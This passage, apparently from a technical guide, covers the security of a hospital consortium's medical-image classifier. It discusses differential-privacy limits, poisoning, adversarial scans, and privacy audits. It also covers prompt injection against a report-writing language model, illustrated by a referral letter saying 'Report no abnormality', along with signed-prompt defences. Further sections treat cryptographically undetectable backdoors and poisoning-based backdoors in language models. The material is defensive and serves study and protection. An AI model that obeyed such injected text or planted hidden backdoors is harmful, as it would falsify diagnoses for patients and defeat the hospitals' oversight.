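If the unit of privacy is a single scan and ε = 1, a patient with five scans has only the protection of ε = 5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the upper limit on an attack's true-positive rate then rises from 0.27 to about 15 percent. For seven copies of a sequence in VaultGemma, ε is 14 and the calculated limit exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Privacy accounting can give somewhat better values for groups, but the protection still weakens quickly as the group grows.

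The hospitals can make the patient the unit of privacy by adding up the gradients from all of a patient's scans before clipping. They must either identify patients who visited more than one hospital, or limit how much each hospital can contribute per patient and count such patients several times in the privacy calculation.

They could also choose the whole hospital as the unit, to hide whether it took part. The server would clip each hospital's update to length *C* and add enough noise to hide any one of them. With ten updates and 11 million weights, the sum of the clipped updates has length at most 10*C*, while the noise has length about 3,300*C* at σ = 1. This method works with many thousands of phones, but it would ruin the hospitals' model.

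### A limit on poisoned records

The group formula also applies to records that an attacker adds or changes. Let *S* be the set of models that label a diseased scan "healthy" when it contains a certain trigger. If training on clean data produces such a model with probability one in a million, then *k* poisoned records can raise that probability to at most the following values, ignoring δ.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
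|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00011% | 0.00027% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.00027% | 2.2% | No limit |
| 100 | 2.2% | No limit | No limit |

At ε = 1, the guarantee no longer limits the attack's probability of success once 14 records are poisoned. To keep the limit at 2.2 percent for 250 poisoned records, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their language models, the hospitals would need ε = 0.04. The δ term grows just as fast, so δ would also have to be tiny. The attack may still fail when the guarantee gives no useful limit, but only experiments can show that.

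The table also assumes that the attacker changes only records and that DP-SGD runs correctly. A dishonest hospital that runs its own training can skip the clipping and send any update. Limiting its influence would mean treating the whole hospital as the unit of privacy, which requires more noise.

### What differential privacy leaves open

A thief can copy a model trained with differential privacy as easily as any other. The patients' privacy guarantee still holds, because it also covers stolen weights, but the hospitals lose income. Noise added during training doesn't protect the scans that clinics submit for diagnosis, because those scans are not training data.

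Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole population, because learning them is the purpose of training. If the classifier shows that a certain shadow on the lung usually means cancer, an employer with a patient's scan can draw conclusions about that patient, whether or not his record was in the training data. The model can also reveal the share of patients with a sensitive condition, because removing one record barely changes that share.

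Differential privacy protects a secret less when it appears in many records. If 200 reports contain the same doctor's private telephone number, a language model may learn it even at ε = 1. Removing duplicates helps, but a program that looks for identical reports will miss a number that appears in 200 different ones.

Finally, a server that skips the noise produces a model that looks normal and may be more accurate. The hospitals can prevent this by adding the noise themselves, having the server run attested code in a TEE, or requiring a proof of private training such as VeriDP's. They also need to test the implementation, because a programming error can remove the protection without anyone noticing.

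## Manipulated inputs and backdoors planted by the trainer

A clinic that earns money from treating a disease may want the classifier to diagnose it in healthy patients. The clinic can alter a scan slightly before submitting it, and keeping the computation secret doesn't prevent this. A company that trains the model for the hospitals can make such alterations far easier by hiding a backdoor in the weights.

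### Encrypting an adversarial example

The linear model from the section on model theft returns "diseased" when 2*a* − 3*b* + 1 is positive. A scan with the values (0.9, 1.0) scores −0.2, so the model labels it "healthy". If the clinic raises *a* by 0.1 and lowers *b* by 0.1, the score rises by 0.1·(2 + 3) = 0.5 to 0.3, and the label becomes "diseased". In general, changing each of *n* inputs by *t* in the worst direction moves the score by

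*t*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

The sum usually grows with the number of inputs, which makes large images easy to attack. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.02, about five of 255 brightness levels, moves the score by 2 if all the changes push it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by only about 0.02. A deep network behaves almost like a linear model for small enough changes to a given scan, so tiny changes can add up in the same way.

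Encrypting a manipulated input does not change the model's output. The clinic encrypts (1.0, 0.9), the server computes an encryption of 0.3, and the clinic decrypts it to get the same wrong diagnosis. MPC and a TEE would also return that diagnosis, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that the agreed model produced it. Even a perfectly trusted party running the model would return it, because the clinic may choose its own input.

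### Does it help to hide the weights?

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the worst direction. Without them, he can use a similar model or query the service.

Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an example made for one model also fools another. Suppose the attacker's own model has the correct sign for only 60 percent of the target's 10,000 weights. If he uses those signs to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, 6,000 pixels move the score the right way and 4,000 move it back, so the score moves by 0.4 instead of 2. To move it by 2, he has to change each pixel by 0.1 instead of 0.02.

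If the service returns scores, the attacker can change a few pixels at a time and see how the score changes. If it returns only labels, he can start with a scan that the model labels "diseased" and blend it into the healthy scan until the label is about to change. He then tries small changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to the healthy scan without changing the label.

Typically, 1,000 queries are enough for such an attack. A clinic with 30 patients a day sends that many in just over a month, so a query limit that allows normal use won't stop an attacker who is willing to wait. The attacker's queries may be near copies of one scan, but encryption hides them from a monitor that could otherwise notice this. Keeping the weights secret therefore slows the attack down but is not a reliable defence for the hospitals.

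### Scrambling scans with a secret key

Some defences transform every image with a secret key before it reaches the model. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) divides each image into blocks and shuffles the pixels of every block in the same secret order, during both training and use. A block of *n* pixels has *n*! possible orders. For a block of 4 × 4 pixels, that is about 21 trillion (about 2⁴⁴), while modern encryption has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

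According to *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022), the defence is meant to keep an attacker without the key from learning anything useful about the model. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested it with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In one, the attacker shuffles an image with a guessed key, computes the adversarial change and reverses the shuffling. Others combined 30 keys or trained a substitute model with the attacker's own key. The paper reports that the defence remained robust.

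However, an attacker who queries the service doesn't need the key, because the service applies it to every input. Suppose the secret key swaps the two inputs of the linear model. The service then computes −3*a* + 2*b* + 1, and the attacker finds these weights with the same three queries as before. The worst change still moves the score by 5*t*, because shuffling doesn't change the sum of the absolute weights. In a deep network, the key may make adversarial examples built on other models transfer less well, but it adds little protection against queries beyond what keeping the weights secret already provides.

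### Randomised smoothing

Differential privacy can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy. PixelDP, which Lécuyer and colleagues published in 2019, adds noise during inference and applies the definition of differential privacy to small changes in a scan instead of changes to one training record. Suppose the noisy model labels a scan "healthy" 10 percent of the time and ε = 1. After any change within the agreed size, it will label the scan "healthy" at most about 27 percent of the time (ignoring δ), so "diseased" will still be the majority label.

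Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived a tighter guarantee in the same year. In their method, called randomised smoothing, the service makes many copies of a scan, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability *p*, which must be above one half, no change shorter than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the certified radius *R* is 0.64.

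The worst case for the defender is a straight boundary between the labels. If 90 percent of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, the boundary is 1.28σ from the scan, so the attacker must move the scan that far to change the majority label.

The radius measures the length of a change as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so even slight changes can exceed 0.64 if they affect many pixels. In a scan of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range has a length of 0.88, which is outside the guarantee. Turning a black patch of 10 × 10 pixels white has a length of 10. More noise increases the radius if *p* stays the same, but it hides small lesions, and σ = 0.5 is already half the brightness range.

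The service also has to estimate *p* by running the model on many noisy copies of the input. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the service can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that *p* is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Running that many copies is feasible for a small unencrypted classifier. Fusion, the protocol that took 8.7 minutes for one image, would need 60 days to process them one after another.

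A certificate shows that small changes won't alter the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Signing scans at the scanner

The hospitals could require each scanner to sign its images with a key stored in its hardware. The server would then reject any scan that someone altered after the scanner signed it. Even harmless compression or cropping invalidates the signature, so the clinic would have to send the original file and let the server process it.

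The signature shows which scanner produced the file, but the scanner signs every image it produces. An attacker can still place an object on the patient that shows up in the image, or scan a different patient. A smoothed classifier offers no guarantee either if the object changes the image by more than the certified radius.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that signatures can make some classification tasks robust. The construction starts with a task whose classifier is easy to fool and attaches a short signature to every input. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still forge a signature for an adversarial example, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't.

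The key for checking the signature is sent with the input, so an attacker might replace it with their own. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the key so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. Conversely, they prove that if attackers with realistic computing power do worse than attackers with unlimited computing power on a task whose examples are easy to generate, then some computational problems must be hard.

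These tasks are artificial, and the paper leaves open whether computational hardness can help with ordinary image classification. The signing scanner resembles the construction, but the proof assumes the attacker acts only after the signature exists.

### Signing a language model's instructions

If the hospitals add a language model that writes reports, its input may include referral letters from strangers. A letter could contain the sentence "Report no abnormality", which the model might follow as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. Filters on incoming text can catch malicious instructions with familiar wording, but attackers can rephrase them.

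Several recent systems authenticate the text instead. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash of the origin, content and metadata to each prompt and checks it before the model processes the prompt. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) marks each part of a prompt as instructions or content, gives it a trust rating and signs it together with these labels. A gateway rejects the prompt if any signature is invalid. An attacker who writes a fake "trusted" label into a document can't produce a valid signature for it.

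However, the gateway also passes a malicious letter if the hospitals' software has correctly signed it as untrusted content. The model then reads the malicious sentence, and the signature can't make the model ignore it. Peh acknowledges that current models have no built-in understanding of these labels, so he explained them in the prompt. In his 300 test cases, successful attacks fell from 260 to none.

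Zero successes in 300 attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 1 percent for attacks of the same kind, and an attacker who adapts to the labels may succeed more often. Peh also didn't test instructions hidden in retrieved documents, which are the nearest equivalent to a malicious referral letter.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, accept that an attacker may fool the model, so their software checks the actions the model requests. Every prompt carries a signed policy and a record of the prompt it came from. The software allows an action only if the earlier prompt, the tool and the organisation all permit it. A later prompt can therefore remove permissions but not add them. If the hospitals' original request forbids access to billing records, nothing written in a letter can restore that access, as long as the software checks every action.

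This is a stronger guarantee than asking the model to respect labels, but it covers only what the policy forbids. The model is allowed to write reports, so it can still write a false one. Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100 percent of attacks in six categories. However, they selected representative attacks, and Rajagopalan works for the company behind the platform they built on.

### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

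Unlike the attackers discussed so far, who could not change the model, a hired trainer can choose its weights. He could then sell a clinic a program that slightly changes any scan so that the model gives the diagnosis the clinic wants.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define such a backdoor with two procedures. The first trains a classifier *h̃* and also returns a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input *x* into *x*′ such that

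‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ γ and *h̃*(*x*′) ≠ *h̃*(*x*),

where γ limits the size of the change. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier *h*. For every such test *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the size of the problem grows. In black-box undetectability, the test may only query the classifier. In white-box undetectability, it also receives the weights.

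One of the two main constructions in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a hidden signature check to an existing classifier. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally on them. The trainer, who holds the signing key, can change an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the check then overrides the classifier's output. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

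In the other construction, the trainer uses the agreed data and training program but tampers with the random numbers. The trainer draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern, and efficient tests can't distinguish them from truly random numbers. Someone who knows the pattern can use it to flip the classifier's output.

| | Hidden signature check | Tampered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable for | Testers who can only query | Testers who also have the weights and training data |
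| Proved for | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard; a variant for ReLU networks assumes that hidden patterns in random data are hard to find |
| Can someone who has seen a triggered input make others? | No | Yes |

Both backdoored classifiers would pass the hospitals' accuracy tests. Undetectable backdoors also limit what a robustness test can achieve. If an honest training method produced classifiers without adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a classifier with an adversarial example for every input. An efficient test of the weights could not tell the two classifiers apart, so it would have to accept both or reject both.

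A proof of training, described earlier, can show that the trainer ran the agreed program, but it must also cover the random numbers used in training. The hospitals can generate these together. Each hospital commits to a random number, then all reveal their numbers and add them, wrapping the sum around within a fixed range. The result is the starting point for generating the random numbers used in training. It is unpredictable if at least one hospital is honest and every hospital reveals its number. But the hospitals may have hired the trainer for his expertise and let him design the program or select the data. In that case, a proof that he ran the program correctly does not rule out other backdoors.

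#### Smoothing against a dishonest trainer

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's scores over noisy copies of an input prevents small changes to that input from having a large effect on the result, even if the trainer is malicious. The defence works only if the backdoor's changes stay below a certain size. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Stopping those takes more noise, which eventually makes the model useless.

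*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way around smoothing. The trainer can make the model wrong for one patient's scan and everything similar to it, so the noisy copies of the scan agree on the wrong diagnosis. This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, which guarantees similar scores for similar scans and good accuracy on average, but not a correct answer for every patient.

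### Can poisoned labels plant an undetectable backdoor?

A dishonest hospital that only mislabels scans has less power than a hired trainer. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a hospital can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

Suppose the hospital labels 10,000 scans according to a secret rule, and the model trained on them learns to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many examples, each marked as trigger or non-trigger, can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from those examples, the poisoned model can't learn it either.

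Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results modulo 1,024 and compare the total with 512. The attacker and the defender trained separate models on equally large samples, and the attacker's data contained 10,000 triggers.

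| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 percent of their training examples correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

In practice, the defender's main problem is obtaining trigger examples. In another test, the rule for what counted as a trigger used up to ten secret strings. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with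 10,000 examples.

The theorem doesn't cover a hospital that sends altered updates in federated learning, because that hospital can influence the weights through more than labels. It also excludes poisoned images that the attacker optimised using the secret rule. It concerns only reconstructing the trigger, so it doesn't show that the hospitals will notice a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

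If the correct answers follow a simple pattern, the hospitals can avoid running the model on the suspicious input. Suppose the correct score is 2*a* − 3*b* + 1 and the trainer has made the model return 50 at (1, 1), where the correct score is 0.

1. The defender picks two random points on a line through (1, 1), say (2, 3) and (3, 5).
2. The model returns −4 and −8 for them.
3. The score rises by 4 on the way from (3, 5) to (2, 3). Continuing by one equal step to (1, 1) gives −4 + 4 = 0, the correct score.

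The trainer may have corrupted one of these points too, so the defender repeats the calculation with other lines and takes the median. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works if the model is accurate on most inputs and the defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The defender doesn't need the weights or any labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

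The method magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error below *d* with *n* inputs, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within *d*/(20*n*) on most of them. With 768 inputs, that limit is about *d*/15,000. A related method handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster.

For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, the defender can build an entire clean model. He uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their effects on fresh data. The trainer can't hide the important combinations without making the model inaccurate.

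These proofs don't require trust in the trainer, but the correct answers must be close to one of these simple functions, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. Medical scans meet neither condition; the presence of a tumour, for instance, isn't a linear function of pixel brightness. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice.

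### How far the theorems reach

The theorem about tampered random numbers applies to networks whose first layer stays random. Training a modern classifier changes every layer, and nobody has proved that such a backdoor would survive that training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues present the construction as a proof of concept. The signature-check backdoor works with networks of any depth, but its basic version isn't designed to be hidden from someone who examines the weights.

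Later work has come closer to current models. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights in 2024, so that a defender can't trigger the hidden behaviour even with full access to the model. Christiano and colleagues proved that some backdoors have no efficient defence if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible. In both cases, the attacker chooses the weights or the function directly, as a hired trainer could.

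The hospitals therefore can't conclude from a clean test that a model from an untrusted trainer is safe. The same applies to a public pretrained model they use as a starting point. Training it further on their own data may not help, because a trainer can rewrite any network, making it modestly larger, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Weights that never change during training would at least be a warning sign, and the hospitals can check for them without extra work.

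## Choosing a combination of defences and testing it

No single tool protects the hospitals against every attack on their classifier, and some tools weaken each other. The hospitals should therefore decide what they want to protect, and from whom, before they compare products.

### The order of decisions

1. List what needs protection and for how long. The hospitals have patient records, updates, weights, clinics' scans and the correctness of each diagnosis to protect. A patient record stays sensitive for decades, while the weights lose most of their value when a better version comes out.
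2. List the parties. Decide which of them might collude, and which might deviate from the protocol instead of only reading what they see. A clinic that belongs to the cloud operator counts as part of the operator.
3. Write down every output and who receives it. Labels and scores are outputs, and so are error messages, alerts and the size and timing of each message.
4. Imagine a trusted party that computes exactly these outputs, and try every attack against it. If an attack still works, change the function, for example by adding noise or a query limit, or cover the risk by contract.
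5. Choose tools against the remaining attacks. Reject any tool whose assumptions contradict step 2.
6. Check whether the chosen tools interfere with each other, and agree on acceptance tests with the vendor before signing.

The answers to step 2 affect the overhead. In *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*, a report about nuclear inspections, Martindale, Stewart and colleagues (2020) warn that protocols secure against parties that deviate from the protocol may add further overhead. The choice also depends on the network. Das and colleagues recommend MPC or hybrid protocols for servers on a fast local network, and HE or protocols with few rounds for servers far apart.

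### Which tool works against which attack

| Threat | TEE | HE or MPC | Zero-knowledge proofs | Secure aggregation | Robust aggregation | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reads the weights | Stops, if nobody breaks the hardware | Stops, if the weights are encrypted or shared and the parties don't collude | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Operator reads clinics' scans | Stops, if nobody breaks the hardware | Stops, if the parties don't collude | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
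| Operator runs another model | Stops, if attestation keys stay secret | Stops, if the protocol is secure against malicious servers | Stops, if the clinic has the right commitment | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Server reads one hospital's update | Stops, if nobody breaks the hardware | Stops, if the parties don't collude | No effect | Stops, if enough honest hospitals take part and all get the same model | No effect | Limits, if the hospital adds full noise itself |
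| Hospital sends poisoned updates | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | Limits, if the proved bound is tight | No effect | Limits, if honest updates are similar | Limits a few bad records, if training is honest |
| Customer infers that a patient was in the data | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits, if ε is small and covers whole patients |
| Customer copies the model from its answers | Limits, if it contains a query monitor | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
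| Customer alters a scan | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits small changes, if the service adds noise to the scan |
| Hired trainer plants a backdoor | Limits, if the hospitals approved the training code and data | No effect | Limits, if the proof covers the program, data and random numbers | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Against the customers' attacks, the hospitals mainly need query limits, identity checks, contracts and doctors who look at the scan themselves.

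### Two designs for the hospitals

Suppose both designs use the same classifier. A public image model turns each scan into 768 numbers, which takes about 18 billion multiplications. The hospitals train only a final layer, which classifies those numbers as "healthy" or "diseased", with ε = 1 per patient. A hundred clinics each send 30 scans a day. A rented server costs $1 an hour and runs all day. These figures are assumptions, which the hospitals would replace with their own.

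#### Attested hardware

The hospitals send their updates to attested code in a TEE. For each weight, the code discards the largest and smallest of the ten values, sums the other eight and adds the privacy noise. Martindale and colleagues describe a way to hand over the finished model fairly. The TEE sends everyone an encrypted copy and releases the key only when all have confirmed receipt.

The finished classifier runs in a confidential virtual machine without a GPU. Suppose the processor normally does 100 billion multiplications per second and the confidential mode triples the running time, slightly worse than the largest slowdown Schambach and colleagues measured with a GPU. A scan then takes about 0.54 seconds. The server costs $24 a day for 3,000 scans, or 0.8 cents per scan.

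#### Two companies that share the last layer

Each clinic runs the public image model on its own computer and splits the 768 numbers it outputs into shares for two rival cloud companies, which also hold shares of the last layer. With two classes, only the difference between the classes' weights matters, so the companies need 768 multiplications and one comparison.

All the multiplications fit into one round of messages. If the comparison takes another 11 rounds and each round takes 20 milliseconds, the companies need about 0.24 seconds. With 8 bytes per number, each company sends about 12 kilobytes for the multiplications. A computer at one of the hospitals prepares the triples, with tags that expose altered shares. Each company needs about 37 kilobytes of triples and tags per scan, or 110 megabytes a day, plus some material for the comparison. Two servers cost 1.6 cents per scan.

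This is fast because the clinic does nearly all the work on unencrypted data. HE-OFT, which keeps a similar layer encrypted, took minutes per query, and so did Fusion, which runs a whole image classifier under encryption.

For training, the hospitals use secure aggregation, add the noise jointly and prove that each update is within bounds. The last layer has only 1,538 numbers, so a 32-byte commitment to each takes 49 kilobytes in total, compared with hundreds of megabytes for a full model.

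| | Attested hardware | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Time per scan | 0.54 seconds | 0.24 seconds, plus the clinic's own computation |
| Price per scan | 0.8 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Accuracy lost | Two percentage points for privacy noise (a guess), none from the TEE | The same, and rounding can change labels very close to the boundary |
| Whom to trust | The chipmakers, the operator's staff and whoever reviews the code | The companies not to collude with each other, and the hospital that prepares the triples not to collude with either |
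| Main remaining attacks | Physical attacks on memory, forged attestation, copying, altered scans, poisoned updates that resemble honest ones | Collusion, which leaves no trace, copying, altered scans, poisoned updates within the bound |

To replace the guess of two percentage points with a measurement, the hospitals can train the layer with and without noise and compare the results, with a separate comparison for rare forms of the disease.

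The two-company design is the better choice if training only the last layer gives enough accuracy and the hospitals distrust every cloud company to some degree. If they have to train the whole image model, the two-company design would probably slow to minutes per scan, while the TEE design would take about as long as before. In either design, the privacy noise would also reduce accuracy far more.

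### When tools interfere with each other

Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates from a robust aggregation rule, and encryption hides attempts to steal the model from anyone monitoring queries. The two-company design has both problems. It also lets a clinic enter any 768 numbers instead of an actual scan, which makes the model easier to copy. The companies cannot check a scanner's signature because they never receive the scan.

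Robust aggregation can make privacy noise more harmful. The sum of ten similar updates is about ten times as large as their median, but one patient can change either by at most the same amount. Both therefore need the same amount of noise, which is about ten times as large relative to the median as it is relative to the sum. To limit this effect, the TEE design discards only the largest and smallest values and sums the rest. With ten updates, this leaves eight, so the noise is about 25 percent larger relative to the sum than if all ten were kept.

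If the hospitals publish the seed of their random numbers so that an auditor can check that they added noise, anyone can calculate the noise and subtract it. They therefore have to prove they added the noise without revealing the seed.

### What official guidance covers

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) contains the US government's advice on judging privacy claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in the database. It also says that the lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well.

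NIST's guidelines arrange the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid, with epsilon at the top and exposure during data collection at the base, and say that an evaluator has to examine every part. A hospital that trains with ε = 1 but leaves its scans on an unprotected server has limited what the model can reveal about each patient, but anyone who gets into the server can still read the scans.

The guidelines are about differential privacy, so the hospitals need other documents for the rest of their system. The Weight Custody Manifest specifies when a broker may release a key, and the OpenSSF format specifies how to sign a model. A product that follows both can still leak scans through its log files.

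### Testing the privacy guarantee

#### Training many times

An auditor can test a claimed epsilon by planting a record, called a canary, and checking how well an attacker can tell whether a model trained on it. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) rearranges the limit that differential privacy sets on true and false positives:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Here TPR is the share of models trained with the canary that the attacker recognises, and FPR is the share of the other models that he wrongly flags. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. He then repeats the calculation for the attacker's "absent" answers and takes the larger result. If it exceeds the claimed epsilon, the claim is false.

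Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a program that claimed ε = 0.21 for a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled image and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others. After allowing for chance, they used rates of 4.491 and 0.274 percent, which give

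ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.79.

The program had divided the noise by the batch size one time too many, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. A thousand models, which take about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 percent confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require an attack. If one record can change a batch's gradient by at most *s*, the gradient of a batch of *B* records can't be longer than *B* × *s*. The faulty program failed this check.

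Training many times requires too much compute for a large model but is easy for the hospitals' last layer. If the auditor simulates all ten hospitals on one computer and each run takes ten seconds, 1,000 runs take less than three hours.

#### Training once

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace many runs with many canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and guesses which ones are in the data. He may skip canaries he is unsure about. If the training is ε-differentially private, each guess is right with a probability of at most

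*e*^ε/(*e*^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, up to 73.1 percent of guesses can be right on average, or about 731 out of 1,000. By a bound from Steinke and colleagues, 770 or more correct guesses would refute the claim that ε = 1 with 95 percent confidence (ignoring δ).

In their test on an image classifier with a proved limit of ε = 4, they measured an ε of at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy, though by less than 5 percent, so the hospitals should audit a separate copy rather than the model they sell. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes one-run audits as especially important for federated learning, where repeating the training is impractical. It proposes a tighter calculation that uses the attacker's full scores instead of yes-or-no guesses.

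Some audit reports calculate the margin for chance incorrectly. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a set of auditing tools, includes a resampling method but notes that training on all canaries at once breaks the method's assumption that they are independent. A buyer should ask how the auditor calculated the margin.

#### Why a passed audit proves little

One-run audits miss much of the leakage. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, let the auditor plant arbitrary gradients and watch every training step. With ε set to 2, the audit's estimate of ε averaged only 0.49, or 0.62 with eight canaries per weight. An auditor could therefore easily mistake a model with ε = 2 for one with ε = 1. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), every kind of canary tested at ε = 1 gave a result close to zero.

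Keinan and colleagues explain the gap with three procedures that have no privacy at all:

- A program publishes one random record. The auditor recognises that canary but has to guess about all the others.
- A program publishes the entire dataset in 1 percent of runs and nothing otherwise. A single run will probably show nothing.
- A program publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of secret bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but the auditor doesn't know them.

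Training many times avoids these gaps if the auditor picks the right canary and runs the program often enough. But the guarantee covers every possible record, and an auditor can try only a few. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a failed attack on their chosen image would not have confirmed that the program was private.

#### Looking inside the code

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, test the code directly. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record and reuses the first run's noisy results in the second. Any other difference in how the program behaves shows that private data has leaked past the noise. The tool also measures how much the numbers that go into each noise function change between the two runs. If a program doubles a patient count but adds only enough noise for a change of 1, the tool measures a change of 2 and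 reports an error.

Researchers found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, and stopped checking each implementation after finding its first bug. In Synthcity, the noise drops to zero when two settings have the same value. SmartNoise SDK removes extreme values from the data but then calculates a result from the original data. Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, derives the expected batch size from the number of records, and that number is itself private under the usual definition of differential privacy. This matters mainly for small datasets, and the hospitals can avoid it by setting the batch size to a fixed public number.

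Tests should cover missing values separately. Many programs clip a number only if it is larger than the limit, and that comparison is always false for the code "not a number" (NaN). One damaged scan can therefore get through unclipped and turn the published result into NaN, which reveals that the scan was in the data.

A zero-knowledge proof of private training doesn't replace these tests. Cebere and colleagues note that such proofs show the program matches its description, but not that the program described has the claimed epsilon.

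### Offering the key broker bad evidence

A tester should try to obtain the weights' key on the actual hardware with each of the following:

- a valid report for software with one changed byte;
- a valid report from the day before;
- a report whose certificate the chipmaker has revoked;
- a report from a genuine processor that isn't on the hospitals' list;
- a valid processor report together with a GPU report from another computer;
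- an otherwise acceptable report while the broker can't reach the revocation service.

The broker fails if it releases the key in any of these cases. The last case is easy to overlook because a broker that carries on without the revocation service keeps the classifier available, but it also lets an attacker use a revoked machine by cutting the connection to that service. The tester should also submit correct evidence and check that the broker releases the key, since a broker that refuses every request would otherwise pass.

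A pass covers only the machine that requests the key, and it doesn't rule out a thief with a stolen attestation key. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the memory services and connections around it. The hospitals can check for leaks by submitting a scan with a recognisable pattern and searching for that pattern in the disks, logs and backups outside the TEE. If they find it unencrypted, the scan has left the protected area.

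### Running a client that breaks the rules

To test the two-company design, a tester writes a clinic program that deliberately breaks the protocol. It adds 1 to a share in the middle of the computation, sends a malformed message, repeats an old one or stops halfway. One of the companies should also run a server modified to deviate in the same ways. The protocol should abort without giving a diagnosis. If the clinic still gets a label, the protocol isn't checking the tags, and a clinic could steal the weights as in the SEEK attack.

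The abort can leak information too. If the system detects a changed share only when the hidden number is positive, the clinic learns the number's sign from whether the system aborts. The tester should make the same change to shares of known positive and negative numbers, and compare when the system aborts and which error message it sends.

These tests can expose a missing check, but an attacker may deviate in ways the tester didn't try. Only a security proof covers all deviations, and it applies only if the software matches the protocol that was proved secure.

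### A poisoning drill

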